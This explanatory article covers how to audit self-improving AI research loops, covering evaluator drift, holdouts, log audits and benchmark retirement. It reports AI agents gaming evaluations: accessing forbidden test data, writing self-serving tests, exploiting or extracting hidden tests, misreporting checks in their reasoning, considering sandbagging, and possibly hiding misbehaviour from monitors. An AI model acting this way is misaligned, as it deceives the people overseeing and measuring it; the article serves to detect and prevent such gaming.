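It did less well with the records of the other two systems, even though they usually contained the evidence. One altered report left out a warning that the same validation data had been used both to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three auditors that received this case missed the omission, because the evidence was spread over several experiments and no single record connected them. In another case, the altered report gave a measure of data coverage as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the true figure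 was in a separate file that the summary file pointed to.

DiscoveryAgent saves its state after every action and links each result to its question, code and report. Any team can do something similar by requiring every claim in a report to cite a run number, an output file and a code version. Queen and colleagues built the system that won this comparison, so an independent test would be valuable. Their test also covers only mismatches between a report and its records, so a report that accurately describes a mistaken analysis will pass.

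The same researchers gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper. Four had the paper and its code, and found an average of 0.25 errors each. The other four also had the full records and a model to question about them, and found an average of 3.5 each. The groups were small, and because the second group had both the records and the model, it's unclear how much each one helped. Nineteen of the 33 problems the second group reported matched no planted error, though some of them may have been genuine flaws.

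In one real case, DiscoveryAgent downloaded held-out test data while developing a model to predict the effects of protein mutations, although its instructions forbade this. An audit of the records traced some stored predictions back to the download and identified the round in which it happened. The researchers restored the saved state from the end of the previous round, blocked the relevant web addresses and reran the work from there.

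### What an audit can miss

Some gaming leaves no trace in the log. An agent that memorized a benchmark's answers in training can write them down without opening a file. A script can read data without displaying anything, so the recorder has to track file access as well as commands. Many providers also withhold part of a model's reasoning. A researcher who picks the best of several searches may do so in a conversation that nobody records.

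The reasoning in a log may not match what the agent did. In a pilot by Adeniji and colleagues, three of 30 logs from Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned checking a result but contained no repeated calculation. In one log, the agent corrected a calculator error without mentioning it, using 6 after the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately doing badly on a test and then answered honestly. An auditor should therefore use the reasoning to decide where to look and base the verdict on actions and files.

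An auditor may also share a blind spot with the research policy, especially if both are language models with similar training. Huang and colleagues ran a separate test in which agents had permission to game their tasks. A panel of models confirmed 505 successful exploits, and a second panel, which saw only the submitted code and the score, missed 33 of them (6.5%). The 505 exclude any exploits that both panels missed, so the true miss rate could be higher. Using auditors from several model families may reduce this problem, but people still need to read some logs that every model has passed.

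Huang and colleagues also found that reviewers catch less over time if the policy receives their reasons, so audit reports should go to the custodian and not into the research loop.

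## When the evaluator changes along with the policy

Suppose a research agent scores 60 in March and 75 in June, but its developers retrained the judge model that assigns the scores between the two tests. The agent may have improved, but the new judge may also give higher scores to all work, or only to the kind the agent now produces. A hidden holdout can't separate these explanations if the new judge scores it too. The same problem arises when people revise a grading rubric or when an agent writes its own tests.

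In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), four model reviewers judged the same 100 machine-written papers. The strictest accepted 5% of them and the most lenient accepted 86%. If a team switched from the strictest reviewer to the most lenient, its agent's acceptance rate would rise by 81 percentage points with no change in the agent.

### The cross-scoring table

To tell whether a gain came from the research policy or the evaluator, a team needs saved copies of every version of both. A copy of the evaluator includes the grading code, the judge's prompt and model version, and the answer key. The team should also save each policy's outputs, so that it can score old work with a new evaluator without rerunning the agent. Externally hosted judge models are the hardest to preserve, because the provider may update or withdraw them. A team that depends on one can at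 least rescore a fixed set of old outputs every few weeks to check whether the scores change.

The team then runs the old and new policies on the same tasks and scores both sets of outputs with both evaluators.

| | Old evaluator | New evaluator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 60 | 61 | 1 |
| New policy | 62 | 75 | 13 |
| Difference | 2 | 14 | 12 |

The reported gain is 15 points, from 60 to 75. Two of those points are the new policy's gain under the old evaluator, and one is the new evaluator's extra generosity to the old policy. The other 12 appear only when the new evaluator scores the new policy. Statisticians call this the interaction:

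interaction = (75 − 61) − (62 − 60) = 12

Co-adaptation, the mutual fitting of policy and evaluator, produces this pattern, but so does a better evaluator. Suppose the new policy writes correct proofs by unusual methods, and the old grader rejected any proof that differed from its reference solution. A new grader that correctly accepts these proofs will raise the new policy's score a lot and the old policy's score hardly at all, because the old policy wrote few of them.

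Deciding between these readings requires a reference that is independent of both the policy and the evaluator. For example, experts who had no part in developing the policies or the evaluators could grade a random sample of both policies' outputs without knowing which policy produced which. If they give the old policy 58 and the new one 71, the progress is real and the old evaluator failed to measure it. If they give 58 and 60, the new evaluator overstates the improvement.

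The experts can save time by starting with the outputs on which the two evaluators disagree. Suppose each policy attempted 400 tasks. On the new policy's outputs, the new evaluator passes 60 that the old one failed and fails 8 that the old one passed, which gives the 13-point difference in the table. By reading those 68 outputs, the experts can tell which evaluator is right about each one. They won't find faults that both evaluators share this way, so they should also read some outputs on which the two agree.

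We can use the same counts to check whether the interaction could be due to chance. If the evaluators also disagree on 36 of the old policy's outputs (20 new passes and 16 new failures), and the two sets of disagreements are unrelated, the standard error of the interaction is 2.5 points, so an interaction of 12 points is almost 5 standard errors. With 50 tasks and the same proportions, it would be only 1.7 standard errors.

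A gain may not be real even when the interaction is near zero. If the new evaluator has the same blind spot as the old one, a policy that exploits it will gain 15 points in both columns. Adding another language model as the reference may not help. *How a Biased Judge Silently Disables Skill Retirement in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that model judges have systematic biases, which, unlike random errors, don't average out over many verdicts.

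### Why a team might change the evaluator on purpose

Keeping the evaluator fixed is the simplest way to keep scores comparable, but a fixed evaluator eventually stops being informative. In one experiment, Iacob and colleagues evolved a paper-writing agent against a single fixed reviewer. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the agent's validation papers. It matched human decisions on only about 78% of papers with known outcomes, so its acceptances didn't show that the papers were good. They also no longer distinguished one writing agent from another, which left the search with no basis for choosing between them. *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), an article about the same project, reports that the team's long searches with a fixed evaluator stalled in this way.

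The Red Queen Gödel Machine is a system that first appeared in June 2026. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it can prove that the change is an improvement. The Red Queen is a Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in the same place, and biologists use her name for the idea that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

1. Each candidate in the search is a folder of code that contains a task agent, an evaluator and a "meta-agent" that edits all of it.
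2. The search runs in periods called epochs. Within an epoch, one frozen evaluator scores every task agent, so those scores are comparable with one another.
3. Meanwhile, the search produces challenger evaluators and tests them on an anchor, which is a fixed set of examples with known answers. For paper reviewing, the anchor consists of papers with human accept-or-reject decisions.
4. At the end of the epoch, a challenger replaces the frozen evaluator only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy on the anchor is higher.
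5. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It rescores old candidates only when the search returns to them.

The cautious estimate is the 5th percentile of the Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, where S and F are the numbers of anchor examples the evaluator got right and wrong. A short lucky streak is therefore not enough for an evaluator to be promoted. An evaluator that got 5 out of 5 right has an estimate of 61%, while one that got 52 out of 57 right has an estimate of about 83%.

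Erasing the old scores was essential. When the researchers kept them, the ranking of candidates hardly changed after a replacement (the rank correlation stayed at 0.90 or higher), so the new evaluator had little influence on the search. Because rescoring costs money, the system considers replacements at intervals that double in length, which keeps the total amount of rescoring below twice the number of evaluations in the search. If it rescored everything after each evaluation, the cost would grow with the square of that number.

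The paper also proves that if every evaluator's estimated accuracy is within η of its exact accuracy on the anchor, a replacement can lower the exact accuracy by at most 2η. But the bound covers only the examples in the anchor, which an evaluator can overfit.

### Did the changing evaluators help?

Scores from different epochs come from different evaluators, so Iacob and colleagues used fixed panels to compare the final writers and provers. The panel for mathematical proofs had three graders: a fixed grader, the grader from a rival search that kept its evaluator frozen, and the grader that evolved alongside the new prover. Each prover attempted 20 olympiad problems. The table shows the share of proofs that received full marks, the same measure the search rewarded.

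| Prover | Fixed grader | Rival search's grader | Co-evolved grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by people | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Rival search | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Red Queen search, best prover | 40% | 45% | 60% |

The three graders agree exactly on the first two provers' totals. The third, the Red Queen prover, gets its best result from the grader it evolved with and falls behind the human-designed prover under the other two. Averaged over all three graders, it leads the human-designed prover by 4.33 to 4.07 out of 7, but it trails by 4.03 to 4.08 when its own grader is excluded.

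This looks like co-adaptation, but the co-evolved grader may instead have identified good proofs that the others missed, since it matched human grades better than they did on a separate set of proofs. No person graded the new proofs, but the graders' totals differ by only three or four proofs, so a mathematician could probably settle the question in a day.

The evidence for the paper writer is better. All four reviewers accepted a larger share of papers from the best Red Queen writer than from the rival search's writer: 5% versus 1%, 40% versus 12%, 86% versus 64% and 31% versus 10%. Only the last reviewer came from the same search as the Red Queen writer, and without it the average acceptance rate is still 44% versus 26%. However, all four reviewers are language models and may favor the same style. One of them accepted machine-written papers at up to 1.91 times the rate of human-written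 ones.

In programming, real test suites provide the outside reference. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the Red Queen coder passed 82.1% of the 28 held-out tasks and the rival search's coder passed 75.0%, a difference of two tasks. On another benchmark, Polyglot, the difference was three tasks out of 166.

The evolving code reviewer is unlikely to have caused even that small gain on DeepSWE. Every reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests, and the last one took over only after the search had produced its best coder. Most of the accepted edits changed code that the coder and the reviewer share, so the coder may have benefited from those edits rather than from the reviewer's verdicts.

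### A metric built from ten examples

In *Who Grades the Grader?* (July 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues ask how far a system can get without a reliable metric to start from. Their system, Double Ratchet, has two loops. One writes skills, which are short instructions that help a language model with later tasks. The other builds the metric that the first loop uses to identify failed attempts.

The metric is a combination of small detectors, each of which looks for one kind of fault, such as a program that crashes or a claim without a citation. A typical metric fails an output if any of two or three detectors fires. The metric loop looks for the combination e with the highest value of

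S(e) = A_dev · (A_train)ʷ − λC

Here A_dev is the metric's agreement with the labels on an anchor of five clear failures and five clearly good items. A_train is its agreement with the majority of detectors on 59 to 73 unlabeled tasks, and C is the size of the combination. The constants w and λ weight A_train and C. Another 40 to 48 tasks form a locked anchor that the metric loop never reads.

The researchers compared Double Ratchet with the same skill loop guided by true test results or, for report writing, by the best available rubric. Double Ratchet achieved 106% of the comparison loop's improvement on Python programming, 110% on database queries and 88% on reports. With three runs per task, the first two figures cannot be distinguished from 100%.

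An improving policy is weak evidence that its evaluator works, because practice alone seems to account for much of the gain in these results. On database queries, the evolved metric agreed with the truth only 50% of the time, yet the skills improved as much as with perfect grading. In another test, the researchers removed the safeguards that tie the metric to its anchor. The report metric then passed between 94% and 100% of everything it graded, and the skills still improved about as much.

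The percentages also compare each loop's peak score on the locked tasks, and a peak over 100 noisy rounds is partly luck. The metric never reads the locked tasks, but the skill loop uses them to decide when to undo a change, so they aren't fully held out from the skills.

In the most useful part of the study, the evolved skills gamed the report rubric. The rubric counted tags that link a number to its evidence, and the skills began producing reports with the tag in place of the number. At the peak, about 30% of tags had no number beside them. The rubric score rose by 0.26, but a separate judge model compared each new report with its original version and chose the original in 88% of the pairs where it reached a decision.

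Zhang and colleagues added one detector for missing numbers and rewrote the hints that guided the skills. The share of empty tags fell to about 1%, but the judge still preferred the originals. Its explanations cited the tags themselves as a flaw, although the task requires them. The researchers therefore rewrote the judge's instructions to explain the format and had it judge the same saved reports again. The table shows how often the judge preferred the new reports.

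| | Original judge instructions | Revised judge instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 12.2% | 51.5% |
| After the repair | 12.6% | 77.0% |

The interaction is 25 points, twice as large as in the invented example. The researchers conclude that the repair worked and that the original instructions hid the improvement. They are probably right, because the count of empty tags, which requires no judge, also shows a clear improvement. But they revised the instructions after seeing a result they thought was wrong, which is how evaluator drift often begins. Human readers would have to confirm that the new reports are better in 77% of cases.

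### Tests that the agent writes

An evaluator changes most freely when the agent controls it. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a file of tests and a weak program for playing an Atari game. The agents could rewrite both in each of ten rounds. The researchers measured the program's real performance in hidden games.

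Seven models each wrote programs to play five games. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agents' own tests, but 15 played worse than choosing moves at random. GPT-5.5 gave its Pong program a perfect score, although the program lost by 21 points, the worst possible result.

Some of this gap has another cause. The agents didn't know that the hidden games sometimes repeated the program's previous move, so even careful tests could have missed the problem. But the agents also lost abilities they had gained. In one run on Breakout, a game about bouncing a ball off a paddle, the hidden score went from 17.6 to 7.5, back up to 18.1, and then down to 12.2. Nearly 100% of the agent's own tests passed throughout.

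Guo and colleagues explain why checking such tests more carefully may not help. Let α be the chance that a rule rejects a good change and β the chance that it accepts a harmful one. For any rule that uses only what the agent can see,

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the visible evidence looks in the two cases. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). Suppose an agent's tests pass every good change and 95% of harmful ones, and nobody has any other evidence. TV is then 0.05, so the two error rates must add up to at least 95%.

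The researchers tried two rules, one allowing only stricter tests and the other requiring the program to beat a trivial opponent on the agent's tests. Each rule led to worse play than no rule for four of six models. Their method, SEAL, compares the new program with the current one in separate, hidden games. If the new program scores clearly lower, SEAL rejects it and restores the previous program and tests. It tells the agent only whether it accepted the change. All six models did better with SEAL than with no rule.

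It's less clear how much of this benefit comes from the hidden games. In a smaller comparison with equal numbers of proposals, the average final score was 7.7 with no rule and 15.4 with SEAL. A rule that used the agent's own tests and restored the previous version after a rejection reached 13.9. In the main experiment, where each figure averages only three runs, the same rule did much worse than SEAL for several models, including GPT-5.5 (7.2 against 15.2).

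A hidden audit can also be wrong. In one run with SEAL, a change raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, while real performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL accepted the change and then rejected all 19 later candidates because none matched the inflated audit score.

### When two models learn the same mistake

In *False Frontiers* (September 2026), Chen, Li and colleagues studied a system in which no human writes the questions or answers. A proposer model reads a document and writes a question with an answer. A solver model learns to answer these questions by searching for evidence, and its performance determines the proposer's reward.

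The solver answers each question five times. If k of its answers match the proposer's, the proposer earns (5 − k)/4 when k is between 1 and 4, and nothing when k is 0 or 5. This favors questions that are hard but possible. Suppose the proposer misreads a document and gives 1923 as the year a bridge opened, when the correct year is 1932. If the solver always answers 1932, k is 0 and the proposer earns nothing. But if the solver has already trained on the wrong year from an earlier question, it may answer 1923 once in five attempts, and the proposer then earns the maximum reward for a false answer.

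Chen and colleagues saved every question and later had GPT-6 Astra, which played no part in the training, check the answers against the source documents. They measured false agreement, the share of all answer pairs in which the proposer and solver gave the same wrong answer. Over three rounds, false agreement rose from 0.4% to 6.1% with a small model and from 0.3% to 8.8% with a larger one. The overall rate of agreement also rose, so the system appeared to be improving.

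Asking the same model six more times and accepting only questions with a consistent answer reduced false agreement slightly, to 5.7% and 7.2%. CrossFit reduced it further, to 3.0% and 3.7%. It splits the source documents into two groups and trains a separate solver on each. Each solver determines the reward for questions from the other group, because it hasn't learned the proposer's mistakes about those documents.

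The researchers then kept 3,000 questions and their answers fixed and changed only the solver that scored them. The scores form one row of a cross-scoring table, where each row compares several evaluators on the same policy's output.

| Solver that scores the questions | False agreement, smaller model | False agreement, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary solver | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| A separate solver trained on the same documents | 6.4% | 8.7% |
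| A separate solver trained on a random half of the questions | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| A separate solver trained on other documents | 0.4% | 0.1% |

A separate evaluator did not help when it had learned from the same documents as the policy. Splitting the questions at random helped only slightly, because questions from one document ended up in both halves. A team that trains a judge model should therefore track where the judge's training data came from and group related items before splitting them, as it would when building a holdout.

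The checks in this study relied on another language model, which could also make mistakes. But CrossFit also raised the solvers' average accuracy on seven public question sets, which neither the proposer nor the solver had influenced. Accuracy rose from 40.0% to 48.8% for the smaller model and from 42.8% to 51.2% for the larger.

### How small an anchor can be

Anchors tend to be small because labels are expensive. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoMetrics* that user feedback, the usual standard, is often scarce in early projects or too slow to guide development. Zhang and colleagues tested whether they needed even ten labels by repeating the choice of a report metric with random subsets of their anchor. The chosen metrics agreed with the locked anchor 87% of the time with four labels, 88% with six, 87% with eight and 85% with all ten.

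Those figures are reassuring only for that task. One of the best combinations was among the starting candidates, so the search needed little guidance from the anchor. As a search widens, a tiny anchor quickly becomes too small to distinguish good evaluators from lucky ones. Suppose a search tries 100 evaluators, each of which is right 70% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of the others.

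| Labeled examples in the anchor | Average score of the best of 100 evaluators | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 70% |
| 50 | 85% | 70% |
| 100 | 81% | 70% |
| 500 | 75% | 70% |

With ten examples, at least one of the evaluators will get a perfect score 94% of the time. As with any reused holdout, this inflation is smaller when the candidates are similar and larger when the reuse is adaptive. A team should therefore keep a second anchor that it never uses to choose evaluators, and report their accuracy on that one.

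Detecting a modest improvement in an evaluator takes even more labels. If one evaluator is right 80% of the time, another is right 85% of the time, and they disagree on 15% of examples, a team needs about 470 labeled examples for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The anchors used to choose evaluators in the Red Queen experiments had about 100 examples.

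An anchor can also become outdated, even if nobody has overfitted to it. The anchor for the Red Queen paper reviewers consisted of human-written papers, but their job was to judge machine-written ones. The researchers therefore collected the machine-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human-written papers and about 30% of machine-written ones. These similar rates don't show that its judgments are correct, because nobody established how many of the machine-written papers deserved acceptance. The new reviewer was also less accurate on the human-written papers than the rival search's reviewer, at 80% against 88%.

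It would be better to have experts label a random sample of the policy's recent outputs and add the labeled outputs to the anchor. The team should keep the original examples as a separate group, because an evaluator's accuracy on the enlarged anchor isn't comparable with its accuracy on the old one. If the team has saved its earlier evaluators, it can score them on the new examples as well.

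## Combining the checks and acting on what they find

An alarm from a holdout, a control or a log audit can have several causes, and some don't involve gaming. If each of the three checks raises a false alarm on 5% of honest runs, independently of the others, about 14% of honest runs will set off at least one. A team should therefore run a further test before acting on an alarm, and the combination of results suggests which test to run.

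In the table, a gap means the visible gain exceeds the hidden gain by more than chance would explain. A control fails if the grader credits worthless work or if the loop reports too many discoveries where there is nothing to find. A flag is an auditor's unconfirmed suspicion about a promoted change.

| Holdout gap | Negative control | Log | Likeliest explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
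| No | Passed | Clean | A real gain, or a metric that misses what matters | Measure the outcome that the metric stands for |
| Yes | Passed | Clean | Lucky selection, adaptive reuse, or harder hidden tasks | Rescore the winner with new seeds, and score unrelated programs on both sets |
| No | Failed | Clean | A lenient grader that inflates both sets, or a lenient decision rule | Correct the fault and regrade the old and new versions |
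| No | Passed | Flagged | A false alarm, a leaked holdout, or an exploit that no control covers | Have a person read the log, then remove the change and rescore |
| Yes | Failed | Clean | A decision rule that accepts lucky results | Score the false discoveries on the hidden part of the control data |
| Yes | Passed | Flagged | Stored answers to visible tasks | Remove the flagged code and see whether the gap closes |
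| No | Failed | Flagged | A grader exploit that also works on new tasks, or a leaked holdout | Use a different grader and check who opened the hidden files |
| Yes | Failed | Flagged | Several faults at once | Check the holdout's secrecy first, then the grader, then the selection rule |

Rescoring a winner takes little effort and often reveals that its original score was inflated. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a census of published self-improvement experiments, cites a system called Athanor whose developers re-evaluated 23 of their best candidates. For 19 of them, the original score was higher than the average of the later ones. Without selection bias, that should happen about half the time.

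### When every check is clean

A metric can be wrong even if nobody overfits it and no agent cheats. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a robotics experiment by Jiaming Wang in which an agent developed skills over 123 rounds. The loop accepted a change only if the robot succeeded with it in replays, in side-by-side trials on new scenes, and on a held-out task. Yet the robot never completed the target task, and counting completed tasks was enough to expose the failure. The evaluator for reaching movements used a spherical boundary, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on its surface.

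Open-ended work such as writing has no such simple count, so teams often bring in a second judge. This helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng show that, when the auditing judge's other errors average out to zero,

audited gain − true gain = λ × (b_final − b_start)

where b is the number of points that the original judge's bias adds to a version's score, and λ is the share of that bias that the auditing judge has too. Suppose the original judge likes confident prose, and this adds 10 points to the final version and nothing to the starting one. An auditing judge with a λ of 0.7 will overstate the gain by 7 points. The two judges will differ by only 3 points, so a team that treats their disagreement as the size of the error will miss most of it.

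The census also cites a study by Chenyu Zhou in which a model trained against its own judgments. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of answers that exactly matched the correct ones stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers. A team that suspects this problem needs evidence that doesn't come from a model judge, such as blind grading by experts or a program that checks the facts.

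### A run that fails all three checks

Suppose a loop tries 99 changes to a program that predicts diagnoses from patients' records, and promotes 12 of them. Accuracy starts at 70% on both 500 visible patients and 500 hidden ones. It rises 12 points to 82% on the visible patients and 6 points to 76% on the hidden ones, as in the earlier example. The loop also reports a discovery in 8 of 40 runs with shuffled diagnoses, when its decision rule should allow about 2. An auditor flags 3 of the 12 promoted changes.

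The team first checks whether the hidden diagnoses leaked, because a leak would make the 6-point gain meaningless. It reviews the file-access records and scores the eight false discoveries on the hidden part of the shuffled data. If the records show no leak and the eight programs do no better than guessing, the hidden gain still stands, and the failed control suggests a problem with the decision rule. As calculated earlier, that rule's false-discovery rate is probably about 20% (95% interval: 9% to 36%).

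A lenient rule could explain most of the gap on its own. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate what happens if no proposal helps and the errors are independent. After 99 proposals, the best visible score will exceed the starting score by an average of 2.5 standard errors, or about 5 points here. Real candidates resemble one another, so luck would probably contribute less.

Next, a person reads the three flagged logs, since many flags are false alarms when gaming is rare. Suppose she clears one change because what looked like a stored answer was a standard medical code, and confirms that the other two stored the diagnoses of particular patients in the visible set. The team removes those two changes and rescores the program. The visible gain falls from 12 points to 7 and the hidden gain from 6 to 5. The gap between them shrinks from 6 points to 2, which is less than one standard error, so the stored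 answers probably caused most of the original gap.

If 47 hidden patients went from wrong to right and 22 from right to wrong, the 5-point gain has a standard error of 1.65 points. This was the second comparison on the holdout, so the team should use a 97.5% interval, which runs from 1.3 to 8.7 points. The team could have avoided the extra comparison by reading the logs before opening the holdout. It's usually best to run the controls first, audit the logs after the search, and open the holdout last.

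| Claim | Can the team make it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The cleaned program is more accurate on new patients from the same source | Yes, by about 5 points | The hidden patients had no influence on the search |
| The search raised accuracy by 12 points | No | That figure includes stored answers and luck |
| Each of the ten remaining changes helps | No | The team tested them only as a group |
| The loop has a 5% false-discovery rate when there is nothing to find | No | The measured rate is 20% |
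| Another search would bring a similar gain | Unknown | The team ran only one search on the real data |
| The program works at other hospitals | Unknown | All the patients came from one source |

### Discarding runs and the case of GPT-5.6 Sol

A team should discard a whole run if hidden answers reached it early on, or if the logs are too incomplete to establish when the problem began. Discarding a run loses all its computing time and any legitimate discoveries, so minor findings don't justify it. The auditor that Zhong, Li and colleagues used labels each finding as critical, a warning or information, and a team could decide in advance which of these labels would lead it to discard a run.

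Discarding the runs in which an agent cheated can distort a measurement of its ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, faced this problem in June 2026 when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. On one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

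| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Counting gamed attempts as failures assumes the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes assumes it could have solved them all. Leaving them out can also distort the estimate. When METR did this, it had no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for measuring a long time horizon.

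METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR says this review was for confidential information and changed none of its conclusions.

Research teams can report the result under each way of treating the disputed runs, as METR does. If the conclusion stays the same, those runs don't matter much. If it changes, the team can close the exploits and rerun the affected tasks.

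### Rolling back and rescoring

Rolling back means returning to the last version before the first confirmed cheat. If the two confirmed cheats in the medical example were the fifth and eighth promotions, that version is the fourth. Returning to it discards eight promotions, six of which may be legitimate. Removing only the two bad changes keeps the other six, but the loop selected some of those because they worked with the bad ones, so the resulting program needs its own test.

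The team also has to restore the agent's notes and experiment history from the same moment. Otherwise the policy may read about the trick that worked and try it again.

A team may want to roll back even when nobody has cheated. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give the example of ECG-RSI, a system that interprets recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Over three rounds, its error rate on the feedback set fell from 39.6% to 21.3%. Its successive gains on seven outside benchmarks were 13.1, 3.0 and 0.4 points, and its results on three of them got worse in the last round, so an earlier version might be better for some uses.

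If the fault lies in the evaluator, the team has to repair it and rescore every version it wants to compare. This takes fairly little work if the team saved the outputs. Otherwise, rescoring the starting version and 12 promoted versions on 1,000 patients takes 13,000 new predictions. For agents that work for hours on each task, a full rescore may be too expensive or impossible. When METR (2026) updated its task suite and testing software in January, it re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools.

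### Retiring a test set

OpenAI withdrew its support for two coding benchmarks in 2026. It had built one of them, SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidates. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts.

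They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the instructions left out. Because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, the audit was unlikely to find tests that were too easy to pass.

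Some of these faulty tasks served as accidental negative controls. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which suggested that it had seen the answers in training. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the official fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. In February, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

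That recommendation lasted about five months. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July, reports a new audit in which an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks and five engineers reviewed each one. The engineers judged 249 broken (34.1% of the benchmark), while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 (27.4%). Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so they may contain further faults.

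For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' main complaint was that incomplete work could pass. About another 25% had other faults, mainly overly strict tests and missing or misleading instructions. If no honest solution could pass those tasks, the highest honest score would be about 75%, below the 80.3% that models had reached. Models could have exceeded 75% without cheating, since they can sometimes guess what a strict test requires. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports independent evidence of copying: Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

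Retiring a benchmark makes it hard to compare new results with old ones, and good replacements are expensive. OpenAI cites GDPval as a better but resource-intensive approach, in which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the work. A team that can't afford this can replace its test set one part at a time and run a few saved versions of its model on both the old and new tasks to keep the scores roughly comparable.

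### Why each repair starts another round

A team has to fix the exploits it finds, but fixing them changes which exploits remain. Suppose a policy has found ten ways to game a grader, and a log audit catches eight. Once the team fixes those eight, the only exploits left are the two that the audit missed, even though its sensitivity was 80%. The next search therefore starts out favoring behavior that the audit doesn't detect.

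People who repair the software during a search become part of that search. In the robotics experiment, they made about two repairs to the surrounding software for every skill change the loop accepted. They made each repair in response to what the agent had just done, so the evaluator became fitted to that agent's past behavior.

Penalizing the policy for every alarm is riskier still, because the policy can earn a better score by avoiding detection. GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was fairly easy to see, and METR says it could become more concerned if later models showed much less of it, since they might have learned to hide it. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning. Such training would reward the model for concealing its intentions there.

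A team can slow this cycle by making repairs in batches at planned intervals. After each batch, it should rescore saved versions, write new controls and open a fresh holdout. It also helps to keep one check whose results never lead to a repair or a penalty during the search. If the ordinary alarms stop while that check still finds as much gaming as before, the policy has probably adapted to the alarms.

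### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic published an unusually thorough set of these checks in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

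The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five public benchmarks. A method scored zero overall unless it improved the figure on every benchmark. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the misbehavior.

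The researchers used four tests to find out whether these gains were real and carried over:

- They scored the top-ranked methods on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. All ten beat the untrained model.
- They rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
- They applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains held.
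- They ran Petri, an automated tool that tries to provoke misbehavior in conversation. The trained models did better on almost every kind of misbehavior and length of conversation.

The researchers also used the unseen benchmark to choose which leading method to take into the last two tests, so it became a validation set for that choice. The Petri result is better evidence because it wasn't used to select anything. In a separate experiment, agents that optimized a single benchmark found no method that generalized.

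These tests support the claim that the methods work, but they don't confirm the exact size of the gains on the public benchmarks. As Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge, each top score is the highest of about 150 noisy results, which biases it upward.

One monitor read each method's code before it ran, and another searched the agents' logs afterwards. The log search found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the reviewer (some attempts fell into more than one group). The researchers excluded all 39. Only one, a lucky resubmission, had reached the top three in its ranking.

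The true rate of cheating may be higher, since Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the work of other copies of itself. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because cheating still tends to show up in the model's written reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

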